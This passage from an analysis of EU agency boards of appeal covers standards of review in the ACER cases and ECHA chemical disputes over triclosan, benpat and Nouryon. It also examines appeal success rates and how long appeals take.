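The next case concerned an online platform where traders book pipeline capacity, run by the Polish gas network operator Gaz-System. In 2018, ACER chose the platform for crossing points on the German-Polish border. A rival appealed, and the board annulled the choice because ACER could not prove that it had told the bidders in advance how it would evaluate them. ACER ran a new selection and chose a different platform. Gaz-System appealed, and in February 2020 the board dismissed the appeal, stating in a heading that it would carry out only a limited review of ACER's complex, technical assessment.

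In September 2023, the General Court annulled that ruling by a short order, finding the case manifestly well founded. ACER argued that the appeal had mostly concerned simple questions, which the board had reviewed fully. But the board itself had described the choice and application of the selection criteria as complex, and Gaz-System had contested how ACER applied them. ACER also argued that the 2019 regulation had replaced the one in *Aquind*. The new regulation had taken away the board's power to substitute its own decision for ACER's, but the court found no sign that the legislature had meant to weaken the review as well. The court also attached no importance to the fact that Gaz-System had itself accused ACER of "manifest errors" in its appeal, so an appellant who uses that term still gets the full review.

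Aquind never got a review under the correct standard. It asked the board to reopen its appeal in February 2021, but by then the United Kingdom had left the EU and its single market. In June the board ruled that it no longer had competence, because EU rules no longer applied to future cables between the United Kingdom and a member state. The General Court dismissed Aquind's challenge to that decision in February 2023, a few weeks before the Court of Justice confirmed that the board had used the wrong standard in 2018.

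The company then sued ACER for damages, including more than £130 million in lost profit from transmission services for each year of delay. The General Court (2025) dismissed the claim. The Court of Justice had upheld the annulment solely because the board had not reviewed ACER's decision closely enough. It had not decided whether ACER had misread the condition on risk, and the Advocate General thought that ACER had read it correctly. Because he and the General Court had disagreed about ACER's reasoning, the General Court held that the reasoning could not be manifestly wrong and that ACER did not owe damages for it. Aquind appealed in August 2025, according to MLex's *Aquind appeals ACER’s interconnector exemption refusal to EU's top court* (2025).

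### One finding under three standards

An invented example helps compare the three standards. Suppose the law treats a chemical as persistent if its half-life in river water, the time half of it takes to break down, is longer than 40 days. An agency finds a solvent persistent and orders the manufacturer to monitor rivers near its plants. It relies on a laboratory study that measured a half-life of 46 days. A second study measured 34 days, but the agency set it aside because some of the solvent had evaporated during the test, which would make the half-life seem shorter than it is.

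| The manufacturer's argument | Fresh assessment | Full review | Manifest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first study actually reports 36 days, and the agency copied the figure wrongly | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds, because the court checks that the facts are accurate |
| A specialist's recalculation shows that too little solvent evaporated to explain the 34-day result | Succeeds if the recalculation is sound | Succeeds if the recalculation is sound | Probably fails, because it was plausible to distrust the study |
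| Both studies are sound, but the second deserves more weight | Succeeds if the board prefers the second study | Fails, because a different opinion does not prove an error | Fails |
| A better study, published after the decision, gives 30 days | Succeeds if the new study convinces the board | Usually fails, because the agency could not have used it | Fails |
| The agency never explained why it set the second study aside | May achieve nothing, because the board can supply the reason | Succeeds | Succeeds |
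| (No argument, but the first study used seawater) | The board can act on the flaw itself | The board normally leaves it alone | The court normally leaves it alone |

The second row contains the type of argument that *Aquind* protects. The agency has made a real mistake, but only a specialist can find it, and only a reviewer who can follow the specialist can act on it. The third and fourth rows contain what BASF Grenzach sought but did not get.

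A fresh assessment does not always favour the appellant, though. A board that can fill a gap in the agency's reasons may uphold a badly explained decision that the other two reviewers would annul. It may also notice a point that helps the agency.

### When the science is uncertain

The recalculation in the second row works because it has a right answer, which much of the science in these appeals lacks. Two competent toxicologists can disagree about whether a slight change in the brains of laboratory rats matters for human health without either making an error. In such a dispute, the appellant can prove only that another conclusion was reasonable, which is not enough under *BASF Grenzach*. Full review would therefore help the company little more than a search for manifest errors would, however many scientists sat on the panel.

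A board might also fail to recognise a real error. In its challenge to the benpat ruling, Germany objected that two board members without technical qualifications could replace the view of the experts in the Member State Committee with their own lay opinion. It added that the board had few resources and only one technically qualified member. The General Court answered part of this objection. It held that a board may decide by majority even though the committee needs unanimity, and that the board's workload is much smaller than a national authority's because it does not re-evaluate the substance. It also noted that ECHA's Management Board could appoint additional members and that nothing prevented the creation of several boards.

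The point about workload is sound, and it explains why a narrow scope and a high intensity of review suit each other. A small panel has a better chance of examining three disputed points thoroughly than of redoing years of work by national experts. But a single point can require as much specialist knowledge as the whole evaluation, for example if the result depends on one statistical method. The court also did not directly answer the objection about lay members outvoting the scientist.

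Both courts inferred what the boards can do from the qualifications the law requires of their members. They did not ask whether a particular panel had understood a particular question, and it would be difficult for them to find out. The board's rulings in *Aquind* and *Gaz-System* were easy to annul because the board had said it was looking only for manifest errors. A board that claims to review fully but in practice defers to the agency on every hard question would be much harder to catch, since the General Court looks only for manifest error in the board's technical conclusions.

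## How have the boards handled real technical disputes?

The best evidence of how closely the boards examine the science is their reasoning in particular cases. But the chemicals agency's board gives a single set of reasons for the whole panel, so outsiders cannot tell which ideas came from the technically qualified member. They can still ask which parts of the reasoning needed a scientist and which a careful lawyer could have written alone.

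### Triclosan

The EU put triclosan on its list for evaluation in 2012 over concerns that it might last too long in the environment, build up in living things, poison them and disrupt hormones. The Dutch authority, working with the Danish one, drafted an order for more information. The Member State Committee agreed to it unanimously, and ECHA issued it in September 2014. BASF Grenzach contested four of its requests, and a science consortium linked to the animal rights group PETA joined the case on the company's side.

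The ECHA Board of Appeal issued its *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2016) two years after the appeal. Andrew Fasey, the technically qualified member, prepared the case for the panel as rapporteur, so a scientist was closely involved from the start.

| What ECHA asked for | The company's main objection | The board's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A test of how fast triclosan breaks down in fresh water and sea water, without added sediment | Triclosan sticks to particles, so a test without sediment is unrealistic | Rejected, because triclosan is present in open waters and may persist there |
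| A study of brain and sexual development in rats exposed before and after birth | Rats react differently from humans, and existing studies are reassuring | Rejected, mostly as a difference of scientific opinion |
| A study of sexual development in fish | Existing fish studies show no serious hormonal harm | Rejected, because ECHA had considered those studies and explained their weaknesses |
| Any available information on effects on the heart | The concern comes from one study with little relevance to people | Upheld, because the study was too weak |

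The board examined the water test in the most detail. Under REACH, a substance is persistent if its half-life is longer than 40 days in fresh water, 60 in sea water, 120 in soil or freshwater sediment, or 180 in marine sediment, and exceeding any one limit is enough. The data must also come from "relevant conditions", and BASF Grenzach argued that water without added sediment did not qualify. Triclosan mostly reaches rivers in treated sewage and quickly attaches to particles, so the company wanted to add up to a gram of solids per litre, an option in the same international test guideline.

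The board's answer depends on the difference between a chemical breaking down and a chemical leaving the water. In a tank with sediment, triclosan leaves the water quickly because it sticks to the sediment, where it may remain intact. The measured half-life then reflects the sticking more than the breakdown. ECHA had explained this in its decision. When the board asked about it at the hearing, ECHA said that the existing sediment tests could not show the half-life in open water. The company did not dispute this, or that monitoring had found triclosan in the Great Lakes, large Swiss lakes and the German Bight, which contain little suspended matter. The board concluded that open water was a relevant place to test, even if most triclosan ends up elsewhere.

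BASF Grenzach also argued that one test, in sea water, would be enough, because triclosan was more likely to persist there. The British authority had suggested testing sea water first. But a chemical must also have a longer half-life in sea water to count as persistent. One with a half-life of 55 days in the sea and 45 days in a river would be persistent only in the river, so a test in sea water alone would miss it. The board accepted this reasoning and added that running the tests one after the other could delay a conclusion by several years.

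The dispute over the rat study was harder. Triclosan lowers thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, in rats, and ECHA was concerned that a similar effect in pregnant women could harm their children's brains. The company replied that the rat thyroid differs from the human one. It also cited studies of people, including users of triclosan toothpaste, and said these showed no effect on the thyroid.

Before considering these arguments, the board explained that it checks whether ECHA has properly used its broad discretion in resolving uncertainty. It wrote that an appeal is not an opportunity to repeat scientific points that the agency has already addressed. A company that merely disagrees with ECHA on a scientific point has not shown an error.

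This approach worked well for one piece of evidence, a 2013 rat study that BASF Grenzach relied on to argue that harmful effects were unlikely. The board pointed out that Axelstad and colleagues, who did the study, had themselves written that triclosan might need further assessment for effects on the developing brain.

The board's reasoning was weaker on the differences between rats and humans. It quoted passages in which ECHA had discussed the problem, and concluded that ECHA had considered it carefully. In one of them, ECHA stated that rat results remain relevant because the differences between the species are "qualitative rather than quantitative". This seems the wrong way round. Toxicologists can allow for a quantitative difference, where the same thing happens in both species at different doses, but a qualitative difference means that something else happens, which would make rats a worse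 guide to humans. ECHA may have just swapped the words, but the board reproduced the sentence without comment, although its scientist had prepared the case.

The board did give some reasons of its own. It acknowledged that applying results from one species to another is complex, but considered the requested methods the best available and noted that the company had not suggested a suitable alternative. This is a reasonable answer when the request is to investigate a possible risk, but the company learns little from it about whether its objection was scientifically sound.

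The board handled the fish study similarly. BASF Grenzach relied on this study, which had found no rise in vitellogenin, an egg-yolk protein that male fish produce when exposed to oestrogen-like chemicals. ECHA had replied that the laboratory's measurements were too insensitive to detect even a hundredfold rise. If that is right, the study provided almost no reassurance. The board quoted ECHA's criticism in full and did not examine it further, because the company had not shown what was wrong with it.

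The board struck out only one request, which concerned the heart and was probably the easiest to satisfy. To justify a request, ECHA must show a potential risk, a need to clarify it, and a realistic possibility that the information will lead to better protective measures. Its evidence was a single 2012 study in which researchers injected high doses into the abdomens of animals, whereas people absorb triclosan mainly through the skin and mouth. The board called these results too weak on their own. ECHA argued that supplying existing information was less of a burden than doing a study, but the board held that ECHA still had to establish a concern. Technical members are there to judge the strength of studies in this way, although the company had already pointed out the doses and the injections.

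#### The courts on triclosan

BASF Grenzach sued on 28 February 2017 and asked the President of the General Court to suspend the tests. He refused in July because the company had not shown that the matter was urgent, and its appeal to the Court of Justice failed in May 2018. The board's new deadline for the results was 26 December 2018. The General Court held its hearing two weeks before that date and gave judgment nine months after it. Even if the company had won, the ruling would have come too late for it to avoid the studies, assuming it met the deadline.

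The General Court agreed with the board on the persistence test in a few paragraphs. Under REACH, a substance needs to persist in only one of several listed environments. The company had not disputed that triclosan was present in open water, so ECHA could ask for a test there. The judges needed no scientific training to decide this, because the hearing before the board had already narrowed the dispute to the meaning of the legislation.

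A more awkward fact for the board was that the Canadian authorities had looked at triclosan and concluded that it was not persistent. The court gave this no weight because BASF Grenzach had not raised it in the relevant part of its appeal to the board and did not explain to the court why the Canadian conclusion made the board's reasoning wrong. Neither the board nor the court had to find out why the two regulators had reached different conclusions, though a scientist might have wanted to know.

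In one part of the case, the judges did more technical work than the board. ECHA had stated that BASF Grenzach's file contained no results on the weight or structure of male reproductive organs. The company answered that studies from 1983 and 1986 contained such results. The board replied that it could not judge the studies' relevance because the company had not filed them with its appeal. The company thought this unreasonable, since the studies were in ECHA's database and the board could have asked for them.

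The court had obtained ECHA's administrative file and traced what had happened to the two studies. Elsewhere in its decision, ECHA had explained that the researchers did not dose the animals during the critical periods before and after birth when the reproductive system develops. So even if ECHA's statement about the missing results was false, the studies could not rule out the risk. The court therefore left open whether the board had been wrong to insist that the company file them. The generalist court gave the company a more informative answer than the expert board had, mostly by reading carefully.

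BASF Grenzach also took the board's phrase "a difference of scientific opinion" as a sign that the board had looked only for manifest errors. The court held instead that the board had rejected the company's arguments because they lacked detail or were unfounded. That reading fits the passage on the 2013 rat study better than it fits the board's general remarks about ECHA's broad discretion, which closely resemble a court's description of limited review.

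### Benpat

Nine months after the triclosan decision, the board went much further against the agency. Benpat protects rubber in products such as tyres and pipes from light and oxygen, and a group of companies had registered it at 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes a year. In October 2015, ECHA ordered them to test how fast it breaks down in surface water and, if the result was inconclusive, in sediment. On 8 September 2017, the board agreed with ECHA that more testing was justified, but it annulled two parts of the order and told the agency to delete a sentence from its reasons.

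#### A result that might be impossible

The first ECHA requirement that the board annulled was for the companies to identify benpat's metabolites, the substances into which it breaks down, during the water test. The companies replied that so little benpat dissolves in water that the metabolites would be too scarce to identify.

According to the General Court's summary, the board compared benpat's solubility, at most 45 micrograms per litre of water, with the international guideline for the test, which suggests using more than 100 micrograms, and sometimes more than 1,000, to identify the main breakdown products. Neither ECHA nor the companies could name a suitable method for lower concentrations. ECHA and the German authority, which had drafted the order, said the companies should at least try. The board answered that this left the companies responsible for designing a study that might not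 be possible.

The board no longer required the companies to succeed in identifying the main breakdown products, but they still had to make all reasonable efforts to do so and record those efforts in their report. They would therefore no longer breach the order merely because identification was chemically impossible.

Germany challenged this in court. It argued that the guideline did not rule out identification at lower concentrations, that laboratory instruments had improved since the guideline appeared in 2004, and that its scientific staff assumed the test could work with about half the usual amount. These points are plausible, but Germany did not name a method either, and the court upheld the board because an assumption cannot prove a manifest error.

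The court's limited review usually protects an agency from a company, but here it protected the board from the national experts whose order the board had changed. The review also left open the most interesting scientific question, which was whether a good laboratory in 2017 could have identified the metabolites at 45 micrograms per litre. An analytical chemist on the panel might have had a firm view, but the board did not need one because it relied on ECHA's failure to show that identification was possible.

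#### A test that might not measure the right thing

The other requirement the board annulled was the sediment test. Benpat moves from the water into the sediment, where part of it binds so tightly that chemists cannot extract it. This makes it hard to tell how much has broken down and how much is still there.

ECHA knew about the problem and had set conditions meant to reduce it. For example, the companies had to run the test at 20 °C, so that more metabolites would form, and then convert the result to 12 °C. But at the hearing, ECHA and the German authority confirmed that scientists had no generally accepted way of treating these residues in an environmental assessment. The board concluded that ECHA had not shown the test to be suitable for benpat. It added that ECHA could ask for the test again once it had the water test results and could justify the request.

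The same difficulty had come up in the triclosan case, where ECHA defended a test without sediment by arguing that bound residues made the results of an existing sediment test hard to interpret. A year later, it ordered a sediment test for benpat, which also binds strongly. ECHA could reasonably reply that the conditions it had set for benpat made the difference. Even so, a small board that sees the same test methods repeatedly is better placed to notice such tensions than a court that hears one of these cases every few years. The General Court's account does not show whether the board made the connection.

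Germany's objections to this ruling were stronger. It said the board's reasoning was circular, because the board had removed the duty to identify metabolites in water and then criticised the sediment test for lacking that information. It also warned that if ECHA could order only tests whose success was fairly certain, the substances hardest to study would go untested.

The court answered that the duty to make reasonable efforts remained, and that the board had relied mainly on the bound residues. It also held that ECHA does not have to show that a test will succeed. But if a substance has particular properties that give reasonable grounds for doubt, ECHA must show that the test has a realistic possibility of producing relevant results. The court found no manifest error in the board's view that ECHA had failed to show this for benpat.

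This standard is hard to reconcile fully with the triclosan decision. In that case, BASF Grenzach also gave a specific reason to doubt a test, the difference between rats and humans, but the board required the company to prove that the test was unsuitable. The board probably treated the cases differently because the rat study followed established methods whose relevance ECHA had defended at length, whereas for benpat the agency conceded that there was no agreed way to interpret the results. If so, an appellant does best by finding a gap that the agency's own scientists will admit to at a hearing. A technical member can help draw out that admission by asking the right question.

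#### The sentence about bioaccumulation

Germany won on one point. In its reasons, ECHA had stated that benpat accumulates in living things. The board found that this sentence was irrelevant to an order about persistence. It also found that ECHA had added the sentence after the companies had commented, so they had no chance to respond to it. In the formal part of its ruling, the board decided that the sentence should be deleted.

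The General Court agreed that the sentence did not belong there but annulled the instruction to delete it. The sentence did not support the order, so a complaint about it could not change the outcome, and the board should have dismissed the complaint. The companies could still contest the sentence's claim if an authority relied on it later. The court corrected the board on procedure and left its treatment of the science intact. Germany had to pay most of the costs.

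### Synthetic amorphous silica

In 2017 the board ruled on an appeal by another large group of registrants. The case concerned synthetic amorphous silica, a powder of extremely small particles that manufacturers add to tyres, toothpaste and some foods. ECHA had given the powder's status as a nanomaterial as a reason to order more information. The board held that being a nanomaterial does not by itself show a potential risk, and it struck out part of the order.

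The rule follows from the test in the triclosan case, where ECHA also had to point to evidence of a concern about the particular substance. A lawyer could have derived it from earlier decisions. The technical member's knowledge matters more in deciding what evidence would be enough. For instance, a study of one form of a material may give good grounds for concern about another, but very small particles can behave differently in the lungs from larger ones. Judging how similar the two forms are requires knowledge of particle chemistry and toxicology.

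### Nouryon

The dispute between ECHA and the chemical company Nouryon began with a drop in rats' sperm counts. Nouryon and three other companies had registered an organic peroxide in quantities of 100 to 1,000 tonnes a year. In an existing toxicity study, males on the highest dose, 150 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, had significantly fewer sperm in the cauda epididymis, which stores them.

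In June 2022, ECHA relied on this finding to order an extended one-generation reproductive toxicity study, a large experiment in which scientists expose rats to a substance and follow their offspring. The basic version has groups called 1A and 1B, which test for effects on reproduction. ECHA also wanted groups 2A and 2B, which test for harm to the developing brain, and additional tests of learning and memory.

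REACH requires the basic study for a substance in this tonnage band if earlier studies "indicate adverse effects on reproductive organs or tissues" or "reveal other concerns" about reproductive toxicity. The companies argued that the drop in sperm was incidental and had no toxicological relevance. They also accused ECHA of checking only whether there was an effect, not whether it was harmful.

In September 2023, the board found that sperm is neither an organ nor a tissue, so the drop did not fall under the wording about organs. But it agreed with ECHA that the drop raised another concern about reproduction, and it upheld the basic study and the two brain-development groups. It removed only the tests of learning and memory.

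The classification affected what ECHA had to prove. The wording about organs requires an *adverse* effect, while the wording about other concerns does not. The companies argued in court that a loss of sperm is an effect on the organs that contain it because they wanted the stricter condition to apply.

In *Nouryon Functional Chemicals BV and Others v European Chemicals Agency* (2025), the General Court recalled the usual plausibility test for manifest error, then resolved the argument about sperm largely by reading the legislation. The legislation joins the two conditions with "or", so either is enough. Because the board had relied on the wording about other concerns, it did not matter whether sperm counts as part of an organ, ECHA did not have to prove harm, and the court did not have to decide whether the board's biology was right.

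The two standards of review ask different questions about the same rat data:

| | The board | The General Court |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Was ECHA wrong to see a concern about reproduction? | Does the evidence make it implausible that there was a concern? |
| An expert shows that the drop is within the normal variation between untreated rats | The appeal should succeed if the expert is right | The action succeeds only if no reasonable basis for concern remains |
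| An expert shows that the drop is real but probably harmless | Fails, because ECHA need not prove harm | Fails for the same reason |

The last row shows how much an appeal can depend on the wording of the legislation. If the law lets an agency act on a mere concern, an expert who proves that harm is unlikely has not shown that the agency was wrong to be concerned.

A technical member can contribute most on the question in the middle row. A drop in the highest-dose group could be a real effect, chance or a side effect of general illness. To decide, a toxicologist would check whether sperm counts fell steadily as the dose rose, whether the testes looked abnormal under a microscope, and what counts are usual in untreated rats of the same strain. By the court's account, the board adopted the same ground as ECHA and added the definition of an organ or tissue. In a separate ruling in the same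 appeal, the ECHA Board of Appeal named the chairman, Antoine Buchet, as rapporteur and Nikolaos Georgiadis as the technically qualified member. The chairman therefore prepared this case, whereas the technically qualified member prepared the triclosan case.

The companies won in part on 19 November 2025. According to the official notice on EUR-Lex, the court annulled the part of the board's decision that required groups 2A and 2B. The requirement to carry out the basic study remained in place.

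The companies had mainly argued that ECHA never examined whether the additional groups were proportionate, and that it made manifest errors in judging the need for them. The headnote of the *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2023) includes the phrase "No assessment of proportionality", which suggests that the board did not think ECHA had to carry one out. Either way, a court without scientists, applying the more lenient test, removed a requirement that the expert board had let stand. Courts can do this because much of a technical decision consists of legal questions, such as whether the agency asked what the legislation requires it to ask.

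### Heli-Flight and the aviation board

In one aviation case, EASA's caution kept an aircraft on the ground. The Robinson R66 is a light helicopter made in the United States. At the start of 2012, EASA had not yet issued it a type certificate, the design approval an aircraft normally needs before it can fly regularly in the EU. An aircraft without one can still fly on a special permit if EASA or another authorised body approves its "flight conditions". These are restrictions, such as limits on where and how it may fly, meant to keep the flight safe despite the missing approval.

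Heli-Flight, a German company, asked EASA to approve flight conditions for an R66 helicopter. EASA refused in January 2012, and the board of appeal dismissed the company's appeal that December. The General Court dismissed its action two years later (T-102/13), and the Court of Justice rejected a further appeal in January 2016 (C-61/15 P), four years after EASA's refusal.

The engineering question in a case like this is whether the proposed restrictions make up for whatever the agency has not yet approved. An engineer or test pilot on the board could ask how a particular system might fail, how long the pilot would have to react, and whether a speed or altitude limit would help. The board could also have approved the conditions itself, because in 2012 it still had the power of substitution. The General Court reviewed the refusal only for manifest error, so the board was in practice Heli-Flight's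 only chance of a second engineering opinion.

Later cases cite Heli-Flight only for its procedural holdings. The judges in *Nouryon* relied on it for the rule that a company can challenge only the board's decision in court. They added that if the board has adopted the agency's reasons, an attack on those reasons also counts as an attack on the board's decision. A company can therefore still challenge the agency's engineering or toxicology in court when the board has simply endorsed it.

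EASA's board has received few appeals, although the agency makes many certification decisions. Several factors probably contribute. A manufacturer and EASA's engineers usually work together for years before a final decision, and they settle most disagreements by changing the design, the tests or the operating limits. A refusal also stays in force during an appeal, so the aircraft stays grounded, and a manufacturer may find it quicker to supply the missing evidence and apply again. The board can also no longer grant a certificate itself, which makes winning less valuable.

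Companies may also hesitate to challenge an agency whose engineers will examine their next aircraft. This would be more worrying than if most applicants accepted EASA's engineering judgments, because some poor decisions would go uncontested. The small number of appeals is consistent with either explanation.

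## How often do the boards overturn agency decisions, and how long does it take?

In its first nine years, the chemicals agency's board ruled for the appellant in half of the appeals that were not withdrawn, and an appeal took about 15 months on average. These figures come from ECHA's *Annual report from the Chairman of the Board of Appeal* (2018), which covers 120 appeals and 102 final decisions between April 2009 and June 2018. Of the closed cases, the board decided 24.5% in the appellant's favour and dismissed 24.5%. Appellants withdrew the other 51%, mostly after the executive director had rectified the contested decision or the parties had settled.

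The percentages fit 25 wins, 25 dismissals and 52 withdrawals. A majority of 52 is at least 27, so at least 27 appellants probably withdrew after getting something. The same 102 cases therefore support several success rates:

| What counts as success | Out of which cases | Sum | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ruling for the appellant | All closed cases | 25 of 102 | 24.5% |
| A ruling for the appellant | Cases the board decided | 25 of 50 | 50% |
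| A ruling, a rectification or a settlement | All closed cases | At least 52 of 102 | At least 51% |
| A ruling, a rectification or a settlement | All closed cases except other withdrawals | At least 52 of 77 | At least 68% |

The 50% rate is the best guide to what happens when neither side gives way. A company deciding whether to appeal would care more about the rates that include settlements, but these are the least certain, because some settlements were probably poor compromises and others may have ended disputes between two companies over sharing data.

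Leaving rectifications out would be worse, though, because they often correct real mistakes. ECHA's *Annual report from the Chairman of the Board of Appeal* (2021) gives the reasons for two. In one, ECHA had overlooked information that the company had supplied. In the other, which concerned biocides, it had not given the company a proper hearing or explained its decision well enough. Both companies then withdrew their appeals, so neither case counts as a win.

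Rulings can also be hard to classify as wins or losses. In one biocides case (A-006-2019), ECHA twice refused a company permission to rely on another firm's studies. The board annulled the second refusal because ECHA had not given the company a chance to be heard. It then decided the application itself and rejected it, because the two firms had meanwhile reached an agreement. In a data-sharing case (A-010-2017), the board dismissed the appeal but replaced ECHA's reasons with its own.

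### The figures since 2018

The balance between wins and dismissals hardly changed over the next two years. The board received 170 cases between 2009 and June 2020, according to *Advancing REACH*, a report for the German Environment Agency (Führ, Schenten and colleagues, 2021). It had upheld 22% and dismissed 20%, appellants had withdrawn 35%, and the rest were pending. Appellants had won 52% of the cases that the board decided.

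The board received 29 appeals in 2019, its highest number in a calendar year, but 14 of them concerned closely related zinc compounds and were in effect one dispute. The companies had proposed to test four substances and apply the results to the whole group. ECHA rejected this, and the board found no error in the rejection. The board still annulled most of the decisions because ECHA had addressed them only to the lead registrant of each substance, the company that files the main dossier, and not to the other registrants. These annulments amount to a dozen or so defeats for ECHA if each appeal is counted separately, but only one if the appeals are treated as a single dispute.

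The board's caseload has since shrunk. ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records nine new appeals and six concluded cases, against estimates of 12 and 14. The board annulled only one decision in full, for procedural reasons. The success rate for appellants was probably higher than one in six, because that figure leaves out partial annulments and rectifications. In the same passage, ECHA reports no negative court judgments for the year, although the General Court annulled part of the board's Nouryon ruling in November 2025. ECHA may have counted only complete defeats, or only judgments on decisions by its own staff.

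The last deadline for registering existing substances passed in 2018, which removed most of the data-sharing disputes. ECHA also now makes few decisions under substance evaluation, the procedure behind the triclosan and benpat cases. The fall from 29 appeals to nine therefore does not show that companies have become happier with ECHA.

Few of the board's rulings are challenged in court. By June 2018, parties had challenged three of more than 100. The General Court dismissed one challenge as inadmissible, and in the other two, the triclosan and benpat cases, the board's rulings stood almost entirely. In December 2020, the court also upheld a ruling on how to test whether a substance is persistent. The partial annulment in Nouryon is the most serious correction among these cases.

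### Trade marks and patents

The trade mark office's boards work on a much larger scale. They almost certainly had 3,248 appeals and 2,783 decisions in 2014. Führ and colleagues' comparison of six boards lists these figures in the aviation agency's row and leaves the trade mark office's row blank, but the aviation board has never had such a caseload.

A reversal rate for the trade mark boards would not be comparable with ECHA's, even for the same year, because those boards examine each case afresh and may reverse a decision without finding a mistake in it.

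The European Patent Office, which is not an EU agency and applies its own treaty, publishes more detail. Its technical boards, which have 112 technically qualified members, received 1,477 appeals in 2025 and settled 2,646 (EPO, 2026). The office counts appeals by applicants who were refused a patent separately from appeals in opposition cases, where a rival has challenged a patent after grant.

| Type of appeal, 2025 | Settled | Decided on the merits | Successful at least in part | Share of merits decisions | Share of all settled |
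|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applications | 668 | 242 | 101 | 42% | 15% |
| Oppositions | 1,978 | 1,236 | 791 | 64% | 40% |

The patent boards' success rate again depends heavily on which cases are counted. In 768 cases in 2025, an appellant withdrew after the board had sent the parties its preliminary view of the case. Most of these appellants had presumably learned that they were likely to lose. At ECHA, by contrast, most withdrawals follow a correction or a settlement. Leaving withdrawals out therefore makes the patent boards look more generous to appellants than they are, and probably makes ECHA's procedure look less generous than it is.

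The opposition figures are also weak evidence of how good the patent office's decisions are. Either side can appeal, and a patent owner can narrow the patent during the appeal to save it. An appeal may therefore succeed on a narrower patent than the one the first-level department examined.

### Who appeals, and which cases reach a ruling

Companies appeal a small share of ECHA's decisions, and the share differs greatly by type. In 2019, they appealed two of the 119 decisions ECHA made after checking whether a registration file was complete and adequate, according to ECHA's *Annual report from the Chair of the Board of Appeal* (2020). They appealed almost a quarter of its substance evaluation decisions, according to the 2021 report. For a substance evaluation decision, ECHA must show that the substance may pose a risk, which gives a company more to argue about than a check against a list of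 required studies. ECHA can also use these decisions to order expensive research that isn't on any standard list.

For 2025, CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* reports 323 decisions on registration files and test proposals, and 12 on substance evaluation. There were nine appeals that year, or about one for every 37 decisions. This ratio is approximate, because some of the appeals may contest decisions from late 2024 or decisions of another type. Still, a 50% success rate doesn't mean that half of ECHA's decisions are wrong, because few decisions are appealed and companies tend to contest ones that are expensive, doubtful or both.

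More selection happens after an appeal is filed. Suppose that ECHA corrects every decision it expects to lose and companies drop every appeal they come to see as hopeless. The board would then rule only on the doubtful cases, and each side might win about half of them, whether the agency is careful and makes few doubtful decisions or careless and makes many. The steady balance at ECHA, 50% in 2018 and 52% in 2020, is what we would expect from such sorting. It is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the agency's work or the even-handedness of the board.

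A low reversal rate is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the agency makes few errors or that the board misses many of them. Suppose two boards each decide 100 appeals. At one agency, 10 of the contested decisions contain an error and the board finds all 10. At the other, 50 do, but the board defers to the agency and finds only 10. Both boards overturn 10% of the decisions. Until the Court of Justice's 2023 ruling in *Aquind*, the energy agency's board looked only for manifest errors in complex assessments, so its dismissals were poor evidence that the agency was right.

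A strict board can also lower its own reversal rate, because the agency learns from its defeats. ECHA's 2021 report describes rulings that led the agency to change its practices. The 2018 report argues that neither the number of decisions nor their speed can measure the board's performance, since one ruling can affect how ECHA treats many companies. The board has an obvious interest in this argument, but the zinc appeals support it. The ruling on who must receive a decision applied to a whole category of ECHA's orders, which the success rate cannot reflect.

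Outside scientists could re-examine a sample of dismissed appeals to see whether they failed because the agency's decisions were good or because the board's review was weak. Researchers could also look at the board's reasons for annulling decisions.

### Why decisions fall

The chairmen's annual reports summarise the main rulings, and most of the annulments fall into four groups. The table gives two examples of each.

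| Ground | Examples | What ECHA could do next |
|---|---|---|
| No legal basis | A letter accusing companies of breaching the duty to register jointly; a brain-development test (LANXESS) | Find another provision that allows the measure, if there is one |
| Faulty procedure | The zinc decisions; a cut in registered tonnage (BASF) | Repeat the missing step, perhaps with the same result |
| Missing or unclear explanation | A test on a cosmetic ingredient; contradictory statements about the deadline for updating a file | Explain itself and decide again |
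| Risk or need not shown | Three aluminium salts; a test for Parkinson-like effects of the fungicide ziram | Find better evidence or drop the request |

In the most recent of these cases, LANXESS (A-008-2024), decided in May 2026, the board annulled ECHA's demand for a study of harm to the developing nervous system. Freyr Solutions' *European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) Board of Appeal Upholds Appeal* summarises the reasons. ECHA had relied on a provision in Annex VIII of REACH on effects seen in repeated-dose studies, in which animals receive a substance over a longer period. The board held that this provision does not clearly allow ECHA to demand developmental neurotoxicity tests, which REACH covers in its rules on reproductive toxicity in Annexes IX and X. The ruling did not settle whether the substance harms the developing brain, and ECHA could pursue that concern through substance evaluation,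 but it would then have to show a potential risk.

The BASF case (A-001-2023) was about procedure. REACH requires more information from companies that make or import larger quantities, so a company that moves to a lower tonnage band may not have to do some of the tests. BASF had cut its registered tonnage of 1,6-dichlorohexane. As ECHA summarises the ruling, the agency could not judge the company's commercial reasons only from its production in the previous calendar year, and should have gathered evidence if it suspected abuse. The board held that ECHA had failed to assess the case individually and had therefore breached BASF's right to good administration.

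In December 2017, the board annulled an ECHA decision against another BASF company because ECHA had not explained how it read the relationship between REACH and EU cosmetics law (A-013-2016). The company had proposed a test for a substance used only in cosmetics, and ECHA rejected the proposal. EU cosmetics law bans the sale of products if they or their ingredients were tested on animals to meet that law's requirements. Depending on how one reads that ban, a test on vertebrate animals under REACH could have lost the company its market.

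In 2020, the board decided the question itself in two other appeals and ruled for ECHA on that point. It held that REACH can require animal tests for cosmetic ingredients because REACH also protects workers and others who handle the substance, whom the cosmetics rules do not protect. An agency can therefore lose an appeal for failing to explain a position that the board later accepts.

The cases in the last row of the table come closest to scientific error, but even there the board mostly found that ECHA had not proved its point. For the aluminium salts, ECHA wanted tests for damage to genetic material. The board found that ECHA had not made clear which substance caused the concern, shown a potential risk from the evidence as a whole, or explained how the results could lead to better protective measures. For ziram, the board found that ECHA had not demonstrated a risk of Parkinson-like disorders.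 The board did not conclude that either substance was safe.

### Fifteen months or more

Führ and colleagues, using ECHA's annual reports, give an average of 18 months for 2016, a little over a year for 2017 and 15 months for 2018. The average was also 15 months for cases closed between March 2019 and May 2020, but rose to 19 months in the following year, when the board had no permanent legally qualified member. In 2018 the board aimed for an average of no more than 15 months, and for 80% of final decisions to come within 90 working days of the hearing or the end of the written procedure. It met the first target but reached only 60% on the second.

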